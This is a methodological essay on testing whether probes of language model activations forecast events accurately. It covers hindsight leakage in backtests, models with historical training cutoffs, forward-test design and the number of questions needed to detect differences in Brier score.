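A backtest can reveal the answer to a question that could have resolved only one way by the day of the test. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether we will find alien life before 2040 and already knows the answer. The answer must be yes, because nobody in 2035 could be sure of a no. Similarly, if a backtest run in 2025 includes a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, the answer must be no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. At least 3.8% of the questions that Halawi and colleagues used had resolved early in this way, as had at least 10% of those in another dataset. The remedy is to keep only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the day of the test.

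Hindsight also affects questions that a language model writes from later news articles. News covers what happened, often in detail that nobody would have thought to ask about. One dataset includes a question about whether a body will turn up in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 to answer such questions from their wording alone. It got more than 80% of that dataset's yes/no questions right, compared with 55% for questions from Metaculus and 59% for questions from Manifold, another forecasting platform. Guessing would have got 50%. A probe could learn the same shortcuts, so a researcher should run a text classifier on the questions before training the probe.

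Date limits on search engines are unreliable too. A search for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo, limited to the first nine months of 2024, returned a page dated 14 January that highlighted the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which the Nobel committee did not announce until October. A filter could catch that page but would miss leaks from the ranking of results. When the team searched for "jan 6" with a limit of 2020, pages about American politics ranked high, although the date had no strong link to politics until January 2021.

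A model's stated training cutoff is only a guide. OpenAI gives October 2023 for one version of GPT-4o. When prompted with a November 2023 cutoff, the model correctly gave 15 November as the date Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had met. This doesn't prove leakage, because newspapers were already discussing a visit in October and the model could have predicted the date. The release date is a safer limit, especially for open models, whose weights stay the same after release. But developers now release models sooner after their cutoffs and replace them faster, which leaves fewer questions for a backtest, most of them short-range.

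### Replaying prediction markets

*Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen et al., 2026) avoids live search by replaying questions from the prediction market Polymarket against a fixed archive of 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments. For each question, a model can read only what people posted before a chosen date. *Hindcast* then compares the model's forecast with the outcome and with the market price on that date. Access to the archive improved the Brier scores of eight of the nine models tested, lowering Qwen3-32B's from 0.234 to 0.179. But it reduced accuracy on entertainment questions, most of which asked whether a song would reach number one. Nearly all of these resolved "no", but the models treated fans' enthusiasm as evidence for "yes".

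The archive prevents one kind of leakage, but hindsight still influenced the choice of questions. The team used an automated check to measure how strongly earlier posts supported the eventual outcome, and kept only questions with strong support. This probably removed many questions on which the discussion pointed the wrong way, which are the hardest to forecast. The team also balanced the outcomes, although 83% of the resolved yes/no markets had ended in "no". A probe could therefore look more accurate on the remaining 216 questions than on new ones, and its readings would need a base-rate correction. The median gap between the forecast date and the market's close was only 23 days.

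All nine models have open weights, so researchers could probe them on the same questions. They would still have to keep outcomes from leaking into the probe itself.

### Leakage into the probe

Choosing a layer by its test score makes the probe look better than it is. Suppose 36 layers are equally good and their measured AUROCs have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.02. The highest-scoring layer will, on average, look about 0.04 better than it is. Neighbouring layers share most of their errors, so the real bias is usually smaller. *Grounding Probes* (2026), a paper on probes that detect made-up answers, tuned one setting on its test data and found that this raised AUROC by only 0.0004. But that setting had little effect, and Sarfati and colleagues had 756 probes to choose from. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this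 bias by using cross-validation within the training data to choose the layer.

Similar questions in the training and test sets can cause a larger error. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) used a dataset with several questions about each of many scientists. A neural-network probe on Llama had an AUROC of 0.904 when a random split put questions about the same people in both sets, but only 0.765 when all questions about a person were kept in the same set. The AUROC of a different method, applied to the same model, fell by only 0.009.

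Having the opposite of a training example in the test set is as risky as having a copy. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026), a probe scored 84.5% on a test set that contained exact mirror images of its training examples. Forecasting data would have the same fault if "Party X will win" were in one set and "Party X will not win" in the other. Leakage can also lower a score. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) used pairs of nearly identical texts with opposite labels. A probe at layer 8 was right 24% of the time when a random split separated the pairs between the training and test sets, and 56% of the time when they stayed together.

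Grouping doesn't always make a difference (it changed AUROC by at most 0.003 in the work of Goel and colleagues), but it takes little effort. For forecasts, the groups should be events, because articles in two newspapers can lead to differently worded questions about the same court hearing. Sarfati and colleagues found no exact copies across their splits but did not look for this kind of overlap. Every training question should also have resolved before the date from which the test question is asked. Otherwise, a probe trained on who won an election could learn to favour the winner's name, which would help it on a test question about the earlier primary.

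Reasoning text can leak information too. The GLM models drafted answers and probabilities in their reasoning, which only made the comparison with stated confidence unfair. But if a model can search the web while it reasons, the text might contain the outcome. Taking the probe reading before the reasoning starts avoids both problems.

### Models with a historical cutoff

Another way to prevent leakage is to train a model only on text from before a set date. *Time Machine GPT* (2024) introduced small models for this purpose, with cutoffs from 2011 to 2022. *DatedGPT* (2026) provides a series with yearly cutoffs. He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, trained models of this kind to follow instructions. They describe the accuracy of the resulting forecasts as a conservative lower bound on the accuracy possible without leakage. A yearly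 series also lets a researcher repeat a test in several separate periods, although each model would need its own probe.

Some teams have used much earlier training cutoffs, which leave even the Moon landing unresolved for their models. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents TypewriterLM, which has 7 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1913. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents models trained on Polish text from before 1918 and describes Ranke-4B, a series with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946.

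Luo and colleagues checked the cutoffs by asking several models about 1,744 historical events. The table gives the share of events each model could recall. The higher figure in each range counts all answers with correct details, and the lower figure counts only those that also gave the right year.

| Model | Cutoff | Events before the cutoff | Events after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie (instruction-tuned) | 1930 | 34.5% to 53.3% | 0.0% to 0.9% |
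| TypewriterLM (larger instruction set) | 1913 | 6.2% to 20.3% | 0.1% to 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 (instruction-tuned) | 1900 | 5.6% to 13.5% | 0.0% to 0.2% |

The figures for later events are low partly because the models recall few events, even earlier ones. TypewriterLM recalled at most a fifth of the events it should be able to recall, so its training data probably covers more later events than it can recall. Dividing 0.6 by 20.3 suggests that its knowledge of later events is about 3% of its knowledge of earlier ones. For talkie, the figure is about 2%.

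Luo and colleagues traced two leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to journals that a library catalogue had dated by their first issue. Levine and colleagues report that talkie has learned some details of the Second World War and the United Nations. They also used Claude models to judge its answers and chat with it during training, which may have introduced modern ideas. Luo and colleagues reduced this risk for TypewriterLM by requiring almost every word in its training answers to appear in the historical source text.

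Both teams also measured each model's surprisal on descriptions of events, in bits per byte. Surprisal rose around the cutoff and stayed higher afterwards, as expected if the cutoffs are mostly accurate. But this is weak evidence about forecasting, since a description can have high surprisal just because it contains new words.

No published study appears to have trained a probe on the activations of a model like talkie. Luo and colleagues use "probing" to mean prompting the model and measuring surprise. A probe on talkie would be worth trying because a researcher could score its forecasts for 1950 or 1980 immediately. The questions would have to come from newspapers and speeches of the time, because someone writing them today would tend to ask about things that happened. The model's stated probability would be a weak baseline because, as *Chronologic* (2026) finds, talkie's instruction-tuned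 version seems to struggle even with fill-in-the-blank questions. The output margin would be a fairer comparison.

### A forward test

A forward test avoids most of these problems because nobody knows the outcomes when the researcher takes the readings. It could run as follows.

1. Write the questions, each with a deadline, a source that will settle it, and rules for cancelling it. Record its topic and the event that it depends on.
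2. Freeze the model, the probe, the layer, the reading position, the prompts and any recalibration. Freeze the software too. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, a duplicated start-of-text marker left one probe at chance, and *Grounding Probes* reports lower scores when numerical precision differed between training and use.
3. Give the model the same news for every reading, save that text, and record the probe's reading, the stated probability and the output margin. Recalibrate all three on the same past questions. Other baselines, such as a text classifier, can go in the same file.
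4. Publish the file with a time stamp, along with the comparison that will decide the result. If the questions have to stay private, publish a cryptographic hash, a short code that would no longer match if anyone edited the file.
5. Wait until the original deadlines have passed, even for questions that resolve early.
6. Score all three readings on the same questions, and report the results by topic and by time to resolution.

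Saving the prompts also lets anyone run an open model on them years later and get essentially the same activations. But testing a probe designed after the outcomes are known is a backtest, even if the model has never seen those outcomes.

Results by topic matter because an average score can hide where a probe is useful. Paleka and colleagues give an example with 50 questions about events with a 50% chance and 50 about rare events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but gives only the base rate for the others gets a Brier score of about 0.125. One who gives the base rate for the rare events but improves the Brier score on the others from 0.25 to 0.15 gets about 0.10 overall. Lower scores are better, so the average favours the second forecaster, but someone concerned with rare events such as earthquakes would prefer the first.

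### How many questions it takes

Suppose the probe's probability that the Rhine will fall below 80 centimetres at Kaub in August 2027 is 0.70, and the model's stated probability is 0.55. If the river falls below the mark, the probe's squared error is 0.09 and the model's is 0.2025, so the probe's is lower by 0.1125. If it doesn't, the probe's is higher by 0.1875. When the two outcomes are equally likely, the difference between the errors has a standard deviation of 0.15, the same as the gap between the two forecasts. A real advantage of 0.01 is therefore small compared with the chance variation on any one question.

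The number of independent questions needed to detect a mean difference δ is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / δ²

where SD is the standard deviation of the paired differences. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, which is the chance of a significant result if the difference is real. With an SD of 0.15, the numbers are as follows.

| Mean difference in Brier score | Independent questions |
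|---|---|
| 0.02 | about 440 |
| 0.01 | about 1,760 |
| 0.005 | about 7,060 |

With 302 questions, as in the OpenForesight test set, a researcher could reliably detect a difference only if it were about 0.024 or larger. Dividing 1,760 questions equally among eight topics leaves 220 for each, which raises the smallest detectable difference to about 0.028. Results for single topics will therefore usually be only suggestive.

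Measuring calibration also takes many questions. If a probe makes 100 forecasts of 70% and is perfectly calibrated, the share that come true has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/100), or 4.6 percentage points. A result of 62% would be within two standard errors of 70%, which is consistent with perfect calibration. Reducing the standard error to 2 points takes 525 forecasts at 70% alone.

### Questions settled by the same event

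These numbers assume that the questions are independent. Ten gauges along the Rhine in one dry August are not, because low water at one makes low water at the others more likely. If questions come in groups of m, and the paired differences within a group have a correlation of r, then n questions count as about

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

With groups of five and a correlation of 0.3 within each group, 1,760 questions provide only as much information as 800 independent ones, and the researcher would need about 3,870 to match 1,760 independent questions. If the correlation is 1, each group counts as one question, whatever its size. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* computes its confidence intervals by resampling whole questions, because several answers to one question are not independent. A forecasting study should resample whole events for the same reason.

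Some events affect nearly every question in a period. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a hidden coin toss that decides whether a long series of later tosses will come up heads 2/3 or 1/3 of the time. Before anything happens, the right forecast for each toss is 1/2, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. Someone who always forecasts 2/3 expects a score of 0.22 if the hidden toss favours heads and 0.33 if it favours tails. So half the time, always forecasting 2/3 beats forecasting 1/2, and adding more tosses to the same series doesn't change this.

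A presidential election affects the answers to many political questions for the following year. A probe that happened to lean towards the winner would look excellent in that year. Repeating the test over several periods with different starting dates would keep one election from deciding all the results. A probe on TypewriterLM would have the same problem, since the First World War changed the answers to a large share of the questions that someone could have asked in 1913.

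### Generating and resolving questions automatically

Few research teams can write thousands of questions by hand. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues at FutureSearch used language-model agents that can search the web. The agents drafted 14,073 questions from 2,500 texts, mostly news articles. Other agents checked whether each question was clear, worth forecasting and possible to resolve automatically. The team kept only the questions with top marks on all three, then removed duplicates, which left 1,499.

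The questions date from late September and early October 2025 and cover events up to the end of December. In January 2026, three agents running Gemini 3 Pro looked up the answers, and one running Claude Opus 4.5 broke ties. The agents disagreed on 131 questions. An expert then checked 100 questions by hand and found two wrong answers and two questions that the agents should have cancelled. From this sample, the team estimates that 3.9% of the questions need cancelling (95% interval 1.1% to 8.4%) and that 4.9% have the wrong resolution (1.6% to 9.8%). Metaculus has historically cancelled about 8% of its questions. Checking by hand took 13 minutes per question, so checking the full set would take about 325 hours.

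Wrong resolutions make cautious forecasts score better than they should. If 5% of outcomes, chosen at random, are recorded wrongly, events with a 95% chance will appear to happen 90.5% of the time. A forecaster who says 0.905 will then beat one who correctly says 0.95 by 0.002, a fifth of the difference that the test is supposed to detect. Paleka and colleagues prove a similar result for the logarithmic score. The errors may not be random, since agents tend to resolve a question as "no" when they can't find a report of the event. A human could recheck the questions on which the probe and the stated probability differ most, because these affect the comparison most, but should not see the readings while doing so.

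Bosse and colleagues also tested whether breaking questions into smaller ones improves forecasts. On 500 questions, the method lowered the Brier score from 0.141 to 0.132. It had the better score in 94.4% of resampled datasets, just short of the usual standard for significance. This implies that the paired differences had a standard deviation of about 0.13, so the assumed 0.15 is realistic, and that 500 questions are too few to establish a difference of this size.

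About 1,440 of the 1,499 questions should remain after cancellations. If they were independent, the test could detect a difference of about 0.011. The team found no duplicates, but different questions can still depend on the same event. For example, separate questions cover the number of named storms, the number of major hurricanes, and the total storm energy in the 2025 Atlantic season. Another 121 questions concern diplomacy over the war in Gaza. With the correlation of 0.3 within groups of five, detecting a difference of 0.01 would take three batches of this size.

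Generated questions can have patterns that a probe could learn. Bosse and colleagues noticed that when a large institution had announced a plan, questions about whether it would act within three months almost always resolved "no". A probe that had learned this pattern would forecast well on such questions, but so would a text classifier.

### Questions that resolve only after decades

Automatic generation doesn't help with a question about 2060. A researcher can still publish the readings now, along with the model's weights and the saved prompts, and leave the scoring to someone else. The question needs to name a source that is likely to survive, or include a rule for replacing the source if it disappears. But the test would come too late to help anyone decide today whether to trust the probe.

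In the meantime, a researcher can ask related questions with earlier deadlines. For a question about sea level in 2060, these might cover the loss of polar ice in each of the next five years. Accurate readings on them would be encouraging, but a probe could track yearly changes well and still miss a slow trend or a sudden break in it. Comparing readings one month, one year and three years ahead would show how fast accuracy declines, although the decline could speed up later. In *Hindcast*, two models' Brier scores barely changed when the team moved the forecast date closer to resolution, but the questions ran for months, so the result is of little help in judging forecasts made decades ahead.

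Only models with historical cutoffs let researchers check forecasts over several decades without waiting. A researcher could train a probe on how events of the 1930s turned out, apply it to talkie's activations for questions about the 1960s, and score the readings the same day. This would test whether probes can work that far ahead at all, but it would not validate a probe on a current model, whose activations and training text are different.

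Beliefs about unmeasured quantities are easier to test, because the researcher can decide when to measure them. To test a probe's readings for arsenic in several hundred districts with no data, a team could publish all the readings, then choose 50 districts at random and sample the wells there. Because the choice is random, the average error in those 50 districts is a fair estimate of the average error in the rest.
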